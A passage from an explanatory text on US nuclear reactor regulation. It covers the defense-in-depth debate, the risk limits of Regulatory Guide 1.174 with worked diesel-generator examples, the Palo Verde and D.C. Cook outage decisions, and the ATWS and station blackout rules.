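If the labor of rewriting rules were the only obstacle to replacing the deterministic requirements, they would gradually disappear. If PRAs will always leave something out, some requirements should stay no matter how good the models become. The commissioners leaned toward the second view, since they called defense in depth a "fundamental tenet" that would continue. They did not specify how many layers a plant needs or how reliable each must be.

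### Two accounts of defense in depth

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) thought that this omission was already causing trouble. In its May 1999 letter to Jackson, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, the committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth that blocked or delayed changes supported by risk analysis. Its examples included new leakage limits for steam generator tubes, less demanding quality assurance for less important equipment, and requirements for digital control systems. The committee also conceded that defense in depth can make up for weaknesses in risk analyses.

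A paper attached to the letter, written by Sorensen and committee members Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, identified two schools of thought.

Structuralists hold that defense in depth is built into the structure of the regulations and of the plants that comply with them. They derive its layers by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" The answers lead them to require a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting their effects, so a plant must have a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely it is to need them.

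Rationalists treat defense in depth as the measures that compensate for uncertainty and gaps in knowledge. They begin with numerical limits, such as the benchmarks for CDF and LERF, and use a PRA to check that the plant meets them. Then they examine the uncertainties, particularly what the model may have missed, and add protection to cover them. They rely on engineering judgment only after they have taken the analysis as far as they can.

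According to Sorensen and colleagues, NRC practice up to then had been structuralist. It had served safety well but had also imposed excessive burdens and overlooked some significant accidents. In one of these, the valves between the high-pressure coolant system and low-pressure pipes fail, and the pipes can burst and release coolant outside the containment. Engineers identified this accident only when they had PRA.

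The four recommended a compromise for the time being. Regulators would keep the structuralist view for the main lines of defense and use the rationalist view for the detailed requirements beneath them. The four thought the rationalist view would eventually provide the better theoretical foundation, once PRA models could handle most of the important phenomena.

### When a layer becomes unnecessary

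The ACRS acknowledged that a plant might conceivably meet the LERF objective with no containment if regulators applied the rationalist view even to the main lines of defense.

A new reactor design might have an estimated core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁶ a year, which is within the range that Siu and colleagues reported for such designs. Even if every core damage accident caused a large early release, the large early release frequency (LERF) would be 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of the benchmark. On these numbers, the design would meet the benchmark without a containment.

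A structuralist would reply that the CDF estimate of 10⁻⁶ may be wrong, and that the containment is valuable because it would still work in that case. If the analysts missed a type of accident and the true CDF is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about the median for American plants, the LERF without a containment is five times the benchmark. A containment that fails in one accident out of ten reduces the LERF to 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the benchmark.

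That reply works only if the accident missing from the risk assessment leaves the containment intact. The accident with the low-pressure pipes doesn't meet that condition, because the coolant escapes outside the building. So structuralists also need to know something about how accidents unfold, and a required layer is worth much less if the same event can defeat it along with the others.

Structuralists do not insist on every layer everywhere, either. In January 2000 a joint subcommittee of the ACRS and the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste (ACNW) met to discuss defense in depth. According to the minutes (ACRS/ACNW, 2000), Gary Holahan of the NRC's reactor office said that the staff had not applied it to events with very low consequences or frequencies. Robert Bernero, a former head of the NRC office that regulates nuclear materials, thought that an emergency plan for an underground waste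 repository would be entirely inappropriate. Dana Powers, the ACRS chairman, opposed imposing defense in depth generally on users of nuclear materials because, he argued, in many such cases the worst consequences are easy to bound, experience is plentiful, and serious accidents develop slowly.

The cap on consequences is the most convincing of these grounds for dropping a layer. If the worst possible accident is small, it stays small even when the estimate of its probability is badly wrong. This argument doesn't apply to a power reactor, because its worst accident is very large. A regulator would have to trust the low probability estimate to remove a reactor's containment on rationalist grounds.

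### Letting uncertainty set the amount

The ACRS wanted quantitative limits on how much defense in depth the NRC could demand. In a letter, the committee proposed that regulators limit both a design's risk estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A design that exceeded either limit would need more protection. The committee would allow more uncertainty the further the estimate fell below its limit.

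Suppose the NRC required a mean large early release frequency (LERF) of no more than 10⁻⁵ a year and a 95th percentile of no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵. A design with a mean of 8 × 10⁻⁶ would meet the first limit. If its uncertainty were typical of a full PRA, its 95th percentile would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the design would fail the second. A stronger containment that halved the LERF would lower these figures to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The regulator would therefore have a reason to ask for the stronger containment, and a reason not to ask for more once the design met both limits.

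The calculated range covers only what the analysts modeled. In remarks that Apostolakis presented to the subcommittee, Powers described a paradox in the rationalist approach, which uses an analysis to decide where a plant needs protection against errors in that same analysis.

In the containment example, if there is a 5 percent chance that the analysts missed something and the true CDF is 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the expected LERF without a containment is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. That is still below the benchmark, so a rationalist could leave the containment out. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected LERF is just over 10⁻⁵, which is above the benchmark, and the containment is necessary. The decision depends on whether the probability of a serious omission is nearer 5 or 20 percent, and analysts cannot get that probability from the PRA.

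The ACRS suggested setting the uncertainty limits low enough to leave room for what the PRA cannot quantify. That is sensible, but someone still has to guess how much room to leave, which the committee acknowledged would take considerable judgment.

Apostolakis suggested a narrower definition to the subcommittee. He proposed that regulators use the term "defense in depth" only for measures against unquantified uncertainty, and handle quantified uncertainty by ordinary analysis. He objected to calling defense in depth a principle because that would put it beyond analysis. He thought asking what remains unquantified would instead make people examine how good the analysis is.

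This partly answers Powers, because analysts often know where their models are weak even if they can't say by how much. The ACRS used fire as its example. To estimate how often a fire damages the cables of redundant systems, analysts multiply recorded fire rates by subjective guesses at what fraction of fires are large enough and what fraction start in the critical places. Because those guesses are weak, there is reason to require strict controls and regular inspections in those places. Fire PRAs also left out the effects of smoke, which is a reason to require barriers against it. In both cases the PRA helps identify where to add protection, but the regulator has to prescribe how much.

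It does not help with omissions that nobody has noticed. Steve Hanauer of the Department of Energy told the subcommittee that the whole discussion had overestimated how much was known, that the uncertainties were greater than risk analysts generally believed, and that multiple barriers were a legitimate response to public skepticism. The later discovery that Japanese PRAs had left out tsunamis supports his first two points.

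The ACRS and ACNW accepted much of this in their joint letter that May, *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (2000). They agreed that "what if we are wrong?" remained a fair question to ask of any PRA. They said the extent of defense in depth should depend partly on the degree of uncertainty and partly on the risk of the activity. In their view, how good each protective measure should be was largely a value judgment and therefore a matter of policy.

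### Whether "keep defense in depth" means anything

If the amount of defense in depth is a matter of policy and the policy does not state it, an instruction to maintain defense in depth may give no guidance. Thomas Kress, an ACRS member and co-chairman of the subcommittee, complained at the meeting that most definitions say defense in depth compensates for uncertainty. He agreed with them but added, "I can't use that," according to the NRC transcript.

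In one practical case, NRC staff required Westinghouse to add a containment spray to the design of its AP600 reactor, and the ACRS endorsed the requirement in 1997. Brian McIntyre of Westinghouse told the subcommittee that the company's basic difficulty had been finding out what balance the staff wanted between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and when it had done enough to limit them. He thought the staff's newer thinking might lead to a different decision.

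Published definitions of defense-in-depth would not have helped Westinghouse much. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reviewed about 60 years of documents and found no consistent definition. Some writers counted two layers and others five. Early writers often meant physical barriers, while later ones meant functions such as prevention and emergency response. Most offered no test of whether a plant had enough defense-in-depth, and the existing tests all relied mainly on risk estimates.

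Those estimates did not lead to an agreed amount either. The balance can be expressed as the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged. The ACRS used 0.5 as an illustration in 1999. The joint letter of 2000 cited 0.1 as the established figure, which together with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ gives the LERF benchmark of 10⁻⁵. One proposal that Drouin and colleagues collected called for less than 0.01, a limit 50 times lower than the ACRS figure.

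Thomas Murley, a former director of the NRC's reactor office, was untroubled by the vagueness. He told the subcommittee that defense in depth had never been a requirement and was an after-the-fact explanation, for Congress and the public, of how the NRC achieves safety. When the agency judged the emergency plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, it compared the plan with specific regulations. On this account, nobody needs to say how much defense in depth is enough, because the rules already set the amount by requiring two independent power supplies, a leaktight containment, and a system that tolerates a single failure.

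Murley's answer works for a plant that has to comply with the existing rules, but less well when someone proposes to change a rule, because the rule cannot then also be the measure of how much protection is enough. This matters because Regulatory Guide 1.174 lists maintaining defense in depth as one of the five principles by which the NRC judges proposed changes to a plant's licensing basis.

Even then, under the instruction, an owner may not remove a main line of defense altogether, however low the estimated risk, or make safety depend on one very reliable component. Beyond that, it mostly gives discretion to the regulator. Sorensen and colleagues noted that regulators had typically acted less aggressively on findings that a requirement was superfluous than on signs of a safety problem. The instruction's vague wording makes that easier. Some of this caution is justified if PRAs are more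 likely to omit possible accidents than to include impossible ones, but it also allows a useless requirement to stay in place without anyone having to defend it.

NRC staff proposed to the subcommittee a way to set the amount without writing probabilities into the rules. Thomas King of the research office suggested a two-part definition. Every plant would have certain fundamental elements, including reliable prevention of core melt, the ability to contain radioactive material, and emergency planning. How the plant implemented them could vary with the uncertainty and with risk goals based on the CDF and LERF benchmarks. The staff would use the definition and goals to derive deterministic requirements, and only those requirements would go into the regulations. Kress and Apostolakis both liked the approach.

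The subcommittee never settled on its own definition of defense in depth, and the NRC tried again to write one after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The argument was still going on in 2022, when Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues published *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin...*, a paper led by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute. They reported that regulators and owners faced more and more questions about defense in depth in individual applications, often without clear guidance on how to answer them. They recommended combining the structuralist and rationalist accounts in one framework.

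## How does a proposed plant change have to pass both kinds of test?

Plant owners face the question of how much defense in depth is enough when they ask the NRC to change a plant's licensing basis, for example to test a valve less often or to run longer with a pump out of service. In July 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, a procedure for judging such requests with the help of a PRA. Revision 3, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), expanded the guidance on defense in depth.

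The guide is voluntary. An owner may use another method or submit no risk estimates, and staff then review the request on traditional engineering grounds. They generally do the same for any request that fits positions they have already approved. Risk estimates matter mostly for requests that go beyond those positions.

A change should satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner explicitly asks for an exemption.
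2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the 1986 safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects afterward.

Only the fourth principle depends directly on CDF and LERF. Staff weigh the results together and treat no single analysis as sufficient, so a low risk figure alone does not justify a change.

The NRC acknowledged that it could have let owners drop any measure not needed to meet the legal minimum of adequate protection, if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than it was worth. It chose the stricter policy because risk estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry.

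### How small an increase must be

For the fourth principle, staff compare the calculated increases in CDF and LERF with numerical limits. The LERF limits are ten times lower.

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How staff treat the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (very small) | Below 10⁻⁷ | They consider it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
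| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ (small) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | They consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | They would not normally consider it |

A change has to meet the limits on both CDF and LERF. Suppose an owner wants to inspect the valves between the high-pressure coolant system and the low-pressure pipes less often, and the PRA shows a CDF increase of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which counts as small. When those valves fail, the coolant escapes outside the containment, so nearly every such accident could cause a large early release. The LERF increase would therefore also be close to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and staff would normally refuse the change.

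Even when a change would add very little risk, staff will look at the plant's total risk if something, such as a history of problems there, suggests that it is well above the benchmark. They then expect the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk.

At a plant with the median American CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of 10⁻⁶ is 2 percent and an increase of 10⁻⁵ is 20 percent. The limits are much smaller than the uncertainty in the total CDF, and they are workable only because many of the model's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison. The remaining errors mostly concern the equipment the owner wants to change, so that part of the PRA needs the closest review.

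The NRC calls the limits "indicative" and deliberately blurred the lines between the regions on its charts. An owner whose change slightly exceeds a limit can argue that the PRA omits some of the change's benefits or overstates some of the risk. Staff do not give this leeway to owners who approve their own changes under a program the NRC has accepted. In August 2017, members of an ACRS subcommittee objected that a draft passage telling those owners to treat the limits as hard criteria did not belong in a general guide. According to the NRC's *Summary of Major ACRS Subcommittee Members’ Feedback*, staff removed the examples and softened the wording but kept the point. This stricter treatment could soon apply more widely, because the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use risk numbers to show that a change needs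 no prior approval.

### Ten more days without a generator

Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, and its license lets it run for a limited time with one out of service. The owner wants 10 more days a year to overhaul the generators while the reactor is running.

The earlier emergency power example gives the inputs. The plant loses the grid 0.05 times a year, each generator fails once in 100 demands, and 5 percent of the failures have a shared cause. Suppose also that the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of five. With both generators available, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year. With one out of service, it is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 10⁻⁴ a year. The CDF is therefore roughly 10⁻⁴ a year higher during the overhaul. Averaged over the year, the increase is:

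10⁻⁴ × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶

This is a small increase, so staff would consider the request if the plant's total CDF were below 10⁻⁴. If a tenth of these accidents caused a large early release, the LERF increase would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is also small.

The owner then offers to bring in a substitute generator that would work about two times in three. That reduces the difference in CDF during the overhaul to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year:

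3 × 10⁻⁵ × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

The increase is now very small, and staff would probably not need the plant's total CDF.

These figures assume a planned overhaul. If the generator is out of service because it broke, the other one may have the same defect. If 5 percent of failures are shared, the chance that the second generator also fails rises from 1 in 100 to about 6 in 100. Ten days without a substitute would then add about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, six times as much as a planned overhaul of the same generator for the same number of days. Staff would not normally consider an increase that large.

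Averaging over a year can also hide short periods of high risk. If an owner disabled enough equipment to raise the CDF to 5 × 10⁻³ a year for one hour, the average would rise by only 6 × 10⁻⁷. As a safeguard, owners who get longer outage times under the guide have to check what other equipment is unavailable before they voluntarily take a generator out of service.

### Allowing for what the PRA gets wrong

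The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty and handles each differently.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about inputs such as failure rates. Analysts spread each input over a range, run the ranges through the model and compare the mean result with the limits. When two components share a failure rate, analysts have to account for that in the calculation. Suppose a type of valve fails either 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent of the time, and analysts think the two rates are equally likely. Both valves have the same rate, whichever it is, so the chance that two such valves both fail is the average of the two squared rates, about 1.8 in 10,000. Squaring the mean rate of 1 percent gives only 1 in 10,000, a little over half the correct figure.

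Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something in the PRA, such as an operator's behavior under stress or failures with a shared cause. Owners rerun the PRA with other reasonable assumptions, and the result should generally stay in the same region. In the generator example, assuming a shared defect moves the risk increase from small to normally unacceptable, so the owner would have to rule out the defect or add protection.

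Completeness uncertainty concerns what the PRA leaves out, and the NRC acknowledges that its size is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. An owner can extend the analysis, accept stricter limits, argue that the omissions do not matter, or design the change so that they do not affect it. For example, if the PRA does not cover shutdown, the owner can restrict the change to periods when the reactor is running.

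ACRS subcommittee members pointed out in 2017 that owners did not have to submit the full range of their CDF and LERF estimates. Staff declined to require it, replying that the guide had used means since 1998 and that using the ranges would probably need a policy decision about which percentiles were acceptable. So Revision 3 does not include the second limit, on the 95th percentile, that the ACRS had once proposed.

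Staff also need to know whether the PRA is sound. According to *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024), they rely on standards written by two engineering societies and on peer reviews that check a PRA against those standards. They then concentrate on the parts that the reviewers found deficient and on the assumptions that could change the decision. The NRC also maintains its own risk models of every operating plant, and 23 of the 67 models include fire.

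The fifth principle, monitoring, is meant to catch what the analysis missed, but serious failures are too rare for it to do so quickly. If a crew tests both generators every month and the failure rate has tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the chance that all 24 tests in a year succeed is still 48 percent. The NRC suggests that owners combine their own results with experience at other plants and track signs of wear. It expects them to introduce the change in stages where the uncertainty is large.

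### Many small changes

The owner of a plant with the median CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make five changes, each adding just under 10⁻⁵, and nearly double the plant's CDF without any single change exceeding a limit. Staff therefore require records of cumulative changes. Each new request should include the calculated effect of all earlier changes that the owner has submitted to the NRC but not yet included in the PRA. If the new request comes close to a limit, the owner should also describe the trend in CDF and LERF.

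These records show gradual increases, but the guide sets no separate limit on their sum. Once the PRA includes an earlier change, that change becomes part of the baseline for the next request. The only numerical checks on the accumulated increase are the benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ for total CDF and 10⁻⁵ for total LERF, and staff apply those with discretion too. The NRC also expects owners to use their PRAs to find requirements that should be stricter, but it mostly leaves them to propose those changes.

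Owners may also combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk offsets an increase. Suppose the owner combines the 10-day generator outage, which adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, with a new pump that reduces the CDF by 4 × 10⁻⁶. The net effect is a decrease, but the NRC places several conditions on such trades:

- The changes should normally be related, for instance by affecting the same system or type of accident.
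- The owner has to evaluate each change separately as well as the total.
- The combination should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant or create significant new ones.
- An increase in risk from likelier events should not be traded against an improvement for unlikely ones.

The last condition would rule out the trade if the new pump helped only after earthquakes. Engineers have good records of how often plants lose grid power, while estimates of earthquake risk depend on which of several competing models the analysts prefer. Without the condition, an owner could offset a well-measured increase in risk with a doubtful reduction. If the owner later modifies part of an approved combination, the owner also has to show that the rest is still acceptable.

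### How the generator change could still fail

With the substitute generator, the 10-day outage easily meets the risk limits. It still has to be consistent with defense in depth, which Revision 3 divides into four layers: a robust plant, prevention of core damage, containment, and protection of the public after a release. The NRC lists seven considerations for judging the effect of a change. The owner should:

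1. keep a reasonable balance among the four layers, though not necessarily an equal one;
2. avoid relying too much on procedures and programs to make up for weaker equipment;
3. keep enough redundancy, independence and diversity for the expected frequency and consequences of the events a system must handle, allowing for uncertainty;
4. keep adequate defenses against common-cause failures;
5. maintain multiple barriers against the release of radioactive material;
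6. keep sufficient defenses against human error;
7. continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The substitute generator could fail several of these. If it sits on a trailer and the crew has to connect it by hand, the plant is replacing an automatic system with a procedure. The NRC prefers engineered systems and requires owners to justify such a replacement. The crew could also make a mistake while connecting the generator, perhaps at night in a storm. If it draws fuel from the same tank as the remaining generator, one contaminated delivery could disable both. A PRA would include that failure only if the analysts had thought of it, so owners must also check for shared causes without relying on the model.

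The change could also conflict with the plant's design criteria. The deterministic analysis assumes a large pipe break with the grid down, although that combination is too unlikely to add much to the CDF. The pumps would need power within seconds, so a generator that takes an hour to connect would not help. With one generator disassembled and the other as the assumed single failure, no electric emergency pump would run. Plants may accept this loss of protection for short periods, so the dispute is over how long it can last.

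The change must also pass a separate test of safety margin. The plant must still meet the approved engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or the owner must show that revised criteria leave enough room for uncertainty. A substitute too small to run every pump in the analysis would deliver less water, which could be enough to fail this test at a plant with as little licensing margin as Palo Verde.

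Some of these tests are more independent of the PRA than others. The NRC allows risk results to support a judgment about the balance among layers, but not to be its only justification. For redundancy, the owner mainly has to show that the change does not significantly increase risk, so the PRA can largely decide the result. Most of the tests also depend on whether an effect is "significant", and the guide gives no threshold for significance.

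This vagueness was partly deliberate. The commissioners had asked in 2011 and 2016 for precise language on defense in depth, but the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, pointed out that they had also told staff not to develop formal criteria for how much was adequate. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* records that staff agreed to stop calling the seven items "factors", which the institute had found too prescriptive, and call them "considerations" instead. The institute also wanted to delete the seventh, arguing that nobody had defined the intent of each design criterion and that the first principle already required compliance with the regulations. Staff kept it and confirmed that small effects on several considerations could together be enough to fail a change.

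### Two broken generators

Two plants have proposed a change like the one in the generator example to the NRC. Lochbaum (2017), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the NRC's decisions in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

In May 2015 a test badly damaged one of two diesel generators at Unit 1 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. The owner asked to run the reactor for up to 65 days during repairs. NRC staff asked how the plant would cope with a loss-of-coolant accident if the grid were also down and the other generator failed. The owner shut the reactor down and restarted it in late July, after the repair.

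On December 15, 2016, a diesel generator at Palo Verde Unit 3 broke apart during a test. The license allowed the unit to run for 10 days with only one working generator. The NRC extended that to 21 days on December 23 and to as many as 62 on January 4. Staff reasoned that the grid and the other generator would still be available in a loss-of-coolant accident, although at Cook they had asked the owner to assume that both had failed.

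Troy Pruett, an NRC manager who oversaw the inspectors at Palo Verde, filed formal dissents against both approvals. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarizes the report of the panel that reviewed his dissents. The panel found no discernible difference between the two owners' requests and concluded that staff had reached opposite results by interpreting the same deterministic guidance differently. According to Lochbaum, that guidance, issued by the NRC in February 2012, told staff not to review requests for periods longer than 14 days. The panel found that staff had not strictly followed it and recommended that they explain such departures in future.

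Staff had also written that the guidance required more defense in depth against a total loss of power than against a pipe break, because a loss of power was more likely. The panel found no such statement in the guidance, which was deterministic; staff had read a judgment about probability into it.

The risk analysis was also weak. The owner's PRA assumed that no other safety equipment would be out for testing or maintenance during the 62 days, which the panel found inconsistent with NRC guidance. In the first approval, staff did not independently verify the owner's risk estimates or adequately document how they had evaluated the chance that the other generator had the same defect. The second approval required a shutdown if workers found that the other generator could have the same defect.

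The hypothetical plant shows roughly how much that condition matters. There, 62 days with one generator would add 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the CDF after a planned removal. If the remaining generator might share the defect, the increase would be about 10⁻⁴, which equals the whole CDF benchmark. The substitute would reduce each figure by roughly two-thirds. Palo Verde's actual numbers were different, but whether the generators shared a defect could have decided the case on risk grounds alone.

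A majority of the panel still thought the approvals were right. Lochbaum finds that baffling and notes that NRC management chose three of the four members. Lochbaum also points out that in 2007 the NRC had penalized the same unit with a "white" finding, the second lowest of four grades, for an 18-day generator failure. But nobody knew during that failure that the generator was broken, so the crew could not take precautions, which weakens the comparison.

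The two cases suggest that a deterministic principle can stop a change when staff insist on it, but that the procedure does little to make them insist. The 14-day ceiling was the clearest rule available, and staff set it aside without explanation. The number of formal refusals probably understates the effect of these principles, because owners who expect a refusal may withdraw their request or never file one. The ACRS's 1999 complaint also suggests that the principles did block changes.

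The panel suggested that the NRC consider a firm maximum for such outages. In November 2019 the agency published *Proposed Revisions To Draft Branch Technical Position 8-8*, a request for public comment on a new version of the guidance that staff had applied to both plants.

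## How did risk estimates turn into fixed rules on failed shutdown and loss of power?

Owners mostly use Regulatory Guide 1.174 to ask for relief from a requirement. In the 1980s the NRC instead used risk estimates to find accidents that its deterministic rules had missed, and added two rules to deal with them. One covers a reactor that fails to shut down when it should, and the other covers a plant that loses its grid connection and its emergency generators at the same time. In both cases engineers estimated the risk, and the NRC then wrote a requirement that contains no risk figure.

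### A reactor that does not shut down

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about four times a year, usually because of an ordinary event such as a turbine trip. The protection system does this with a scram, the rapid insertion of the control rods. Engineers call an expected disturbance followed by a failed scram an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). The protection system had to tolerate any single failure, so the design basis did not include failure of the whole system.

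The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) describes what would follow a failed shutdown. In a pressurized-water reactor, the core would keep producing heat after its normal cooling fell off, and the coolant would expand. If nobody acted, pressure would rise from its normal level of about 2,250 pounds per square inch to more than 3,200 in 47 to 100 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Above that pressure, the valves for injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons and would stop the chain reaction, might no longer work. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the core normally drives the turbine, but after a failed shutdown it might have to go into a pool of water in the containment. The crew could have as little as two minutes to start injecting boron before the pool overheated.

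In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission set a target of less than one chance in 10 million per reactor-year of an ATWS with serious consequences off the site. The agency had no way to check whether plants met it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* points out. By 1978, estimates of how often a scram would fail ranged from 3 to 110 times in a million demands, depending on whether analysts used naval or commercial records and which failures they counted. NRC staff used fault trees and event trees in *Anticipated transients without scram for light water reactors*, published that April, and still concluded that plants needed corrective measures.

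In 1980, many of the control rods at Browns Ferry failed to go all the way in during a shutdown. In 1983, the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods at the Salem plant in New Jersey did not open, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand 30 seconds later. The NRC noted that the Salem reactor was at low power and that the operators happened to be at the right control panel.

Staff could now estimate the failure rate from actual failures. They used rates of one failure in 4,975 demands at Westinghouse reactors, which include Salem, and one in 5,258 at boiling-water reactors, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand for each type. At four demands per reactor each year, that is one failed scram in about 1,250 reactor-years, or one every 12 or 13 years across 100 reactors.

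### Equipment instead of a target

An earlier proposed rule, the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria for Protection Against Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) Events*, set acceptance criteria, as the rule on emergency core cooling did. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, Dircks (1983) asked the commissioners to approve the final version, which specified equipment instead.

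Staff had estimated the risk by multiplying three numbers: how often a reactor needs to scram, how often the scram fails, and how often the backup measures fail too. For Westinghouse reactors with the new equipment and better-maintained breakers, the result was:

4 × (3 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.048 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

The staff had a goal of 10⁻⁵ but did not make it a requirement because meeting it might have been too expensive for some plants. They estimated that the other three manufacturers' reactors would miss the goal even with the new equipment, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for General Electric and 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering.

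The rule, section 50.62, dates from June 1984. Its current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires the following:

- Every pressurized-water reactor must have equipment, separate from the scram system and different in design, that starts the backup feedwater pumps and trips the turbine.
- Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different scram system.
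- Every boiling-water reactor must have an alternate way to insert the rods, an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a boron system equivalent to 86 gallons a minute of a specified solution in a vessel of a specified size.

The equipment must work "in a reliable manner", with no figure for how reliable.

The risk estimates still shaped the rule's requirements. As water in a pressurized reactor heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which lowers the power and limits the pressure. This effect is weak early in a fuel cycle. Staff assumed it would be too weak to protect Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors for up to half the cycle. Westinghouse reactors had larger relief valves and were vulnerable for far less time, so their owners did not have to install a second scram system.

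The commissioners also recommended, but did not require, a reduction in the number of scrams and a reliability program for the scram system with a numerical performance standard.

### Fewer scrams

By the late 1990s the average reactor had an automatic scram only once every two years. The NRC's evaluation repeated the original calculation with newer data:

| Manufacturer | Expected with the rule's equipment, per reactor-year | Estimate from experience after 1984 |
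| --- | --- | --- |
| Westinghouse | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| General Electric (boiling-water) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Combustion Engineering | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Fewer scrams account for a factor of eight in each row. The NRC inferred that the voluntary recommendation had reduced risk more than the mandatory backup equipment. The comparison can't support that inference, because the "expected" column already assumes that owners had installed the equipment. The comparison shows only how much risk fell beyond the equipment's expected effect, without estimating that effect.

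The newer failure rates also come from a model of the scram system's components that leaves out the failures at Salem and Browns Ferry. Counting whole-system failures through 1995, using the staff's 1983 method, gives a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand for boiling-water reactors, about 20 times the model's figure. With that rate, the calculation gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the goal. This is probably too pessimistic, since it gives no credit for repairs made after Browns Ferry, but whether these reactors meet the goal depends on which failure rate is used.

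### Losing every source of power

Criterion 17 required each plant to have a grid supply and its own supply, but until 1988 no rule required a plant to survive losing both. The Reactor Safety Study had found that this accident, station blackout, could contribute substantially to the risk at one of the two plants it examined. Emergency diesel generators were also failing tests. In a survey published in 1986, 11 of 78 plants had generators that worked less than 95 percent of the time on average, and only 11 had a formal program to keep them reliable.

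The NRC made station blackout an unresolved safety issue in 1980. Its staff and contractors studied grid failures, generator records and accident sequences, and the staff combined the results in a June 1988 report, NUREG-1032. The core damage frequency from blackout varied widely between plants. At some it could be around 10⁻⁴ a year, which is the benchmark for all accidents combined. Severe weather caused most of the long grid outages.

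During a blackout, a plant can cool the core for a while with batteries, steam-driven pumps and stored water. Section 50.63, adopted the same month, requires each plant to be able to do so for a "specified duration" and then recover. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of all alternating current power*, the duration depends on how many spare emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid is likely to fail, and how long it would take to restore.

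### How a plant gets its hours

The regulation has no formula for the duration. NRC staff supplied one in the regulatory guide *Station Blackout* (1988), which uses the four factors to assign a duration of 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours.

| Emergency generators (example) | Each fails at most | Site with low risk of a long grid outage | Medium risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three, one needed | 2.5% of demands | 2 hours | 4 | 4 |
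| Three, one needed | 5% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Four, two needed | 2.5% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four, two needed | 5% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two, one needed | 2.5% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two, one needed | 5% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Three, two needed | 2.5% | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The site's risk level depends on the layout of its power lines, the local grid's record and the weather. To estimate how often severe weather will cut the site off from the grid, the owner adds up the outages expected from snow, tornadoes, storms and hurricanes. Suppose a site gets 40 inches of snow a year, a storm with winds of 75 to 124 miles an hour once in ten years, and one strong tornado per square mile in 10,000 years. Snow contributes 0.0052 outages a year and storms 0.0012. If all the power lines leave along one route, tornadoes contribute 0.0072, for a total of 0.0136. If the lines leave along two routes in different directions, the tornado figure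 falls to about 0.0013 and the total to 0.0077.

The guide's cutoff is 0.01. If the site's other factors are favorable but it has no special means of restoring power quickly, the second route moves the site from medium to low risk. A plant with two generators that each fail 5 percent of the time would have to withstand a loss of power for 4 hours instead of 8. It could achieve the same reduction by lowering each generator's failure rate to 2.5 percent.

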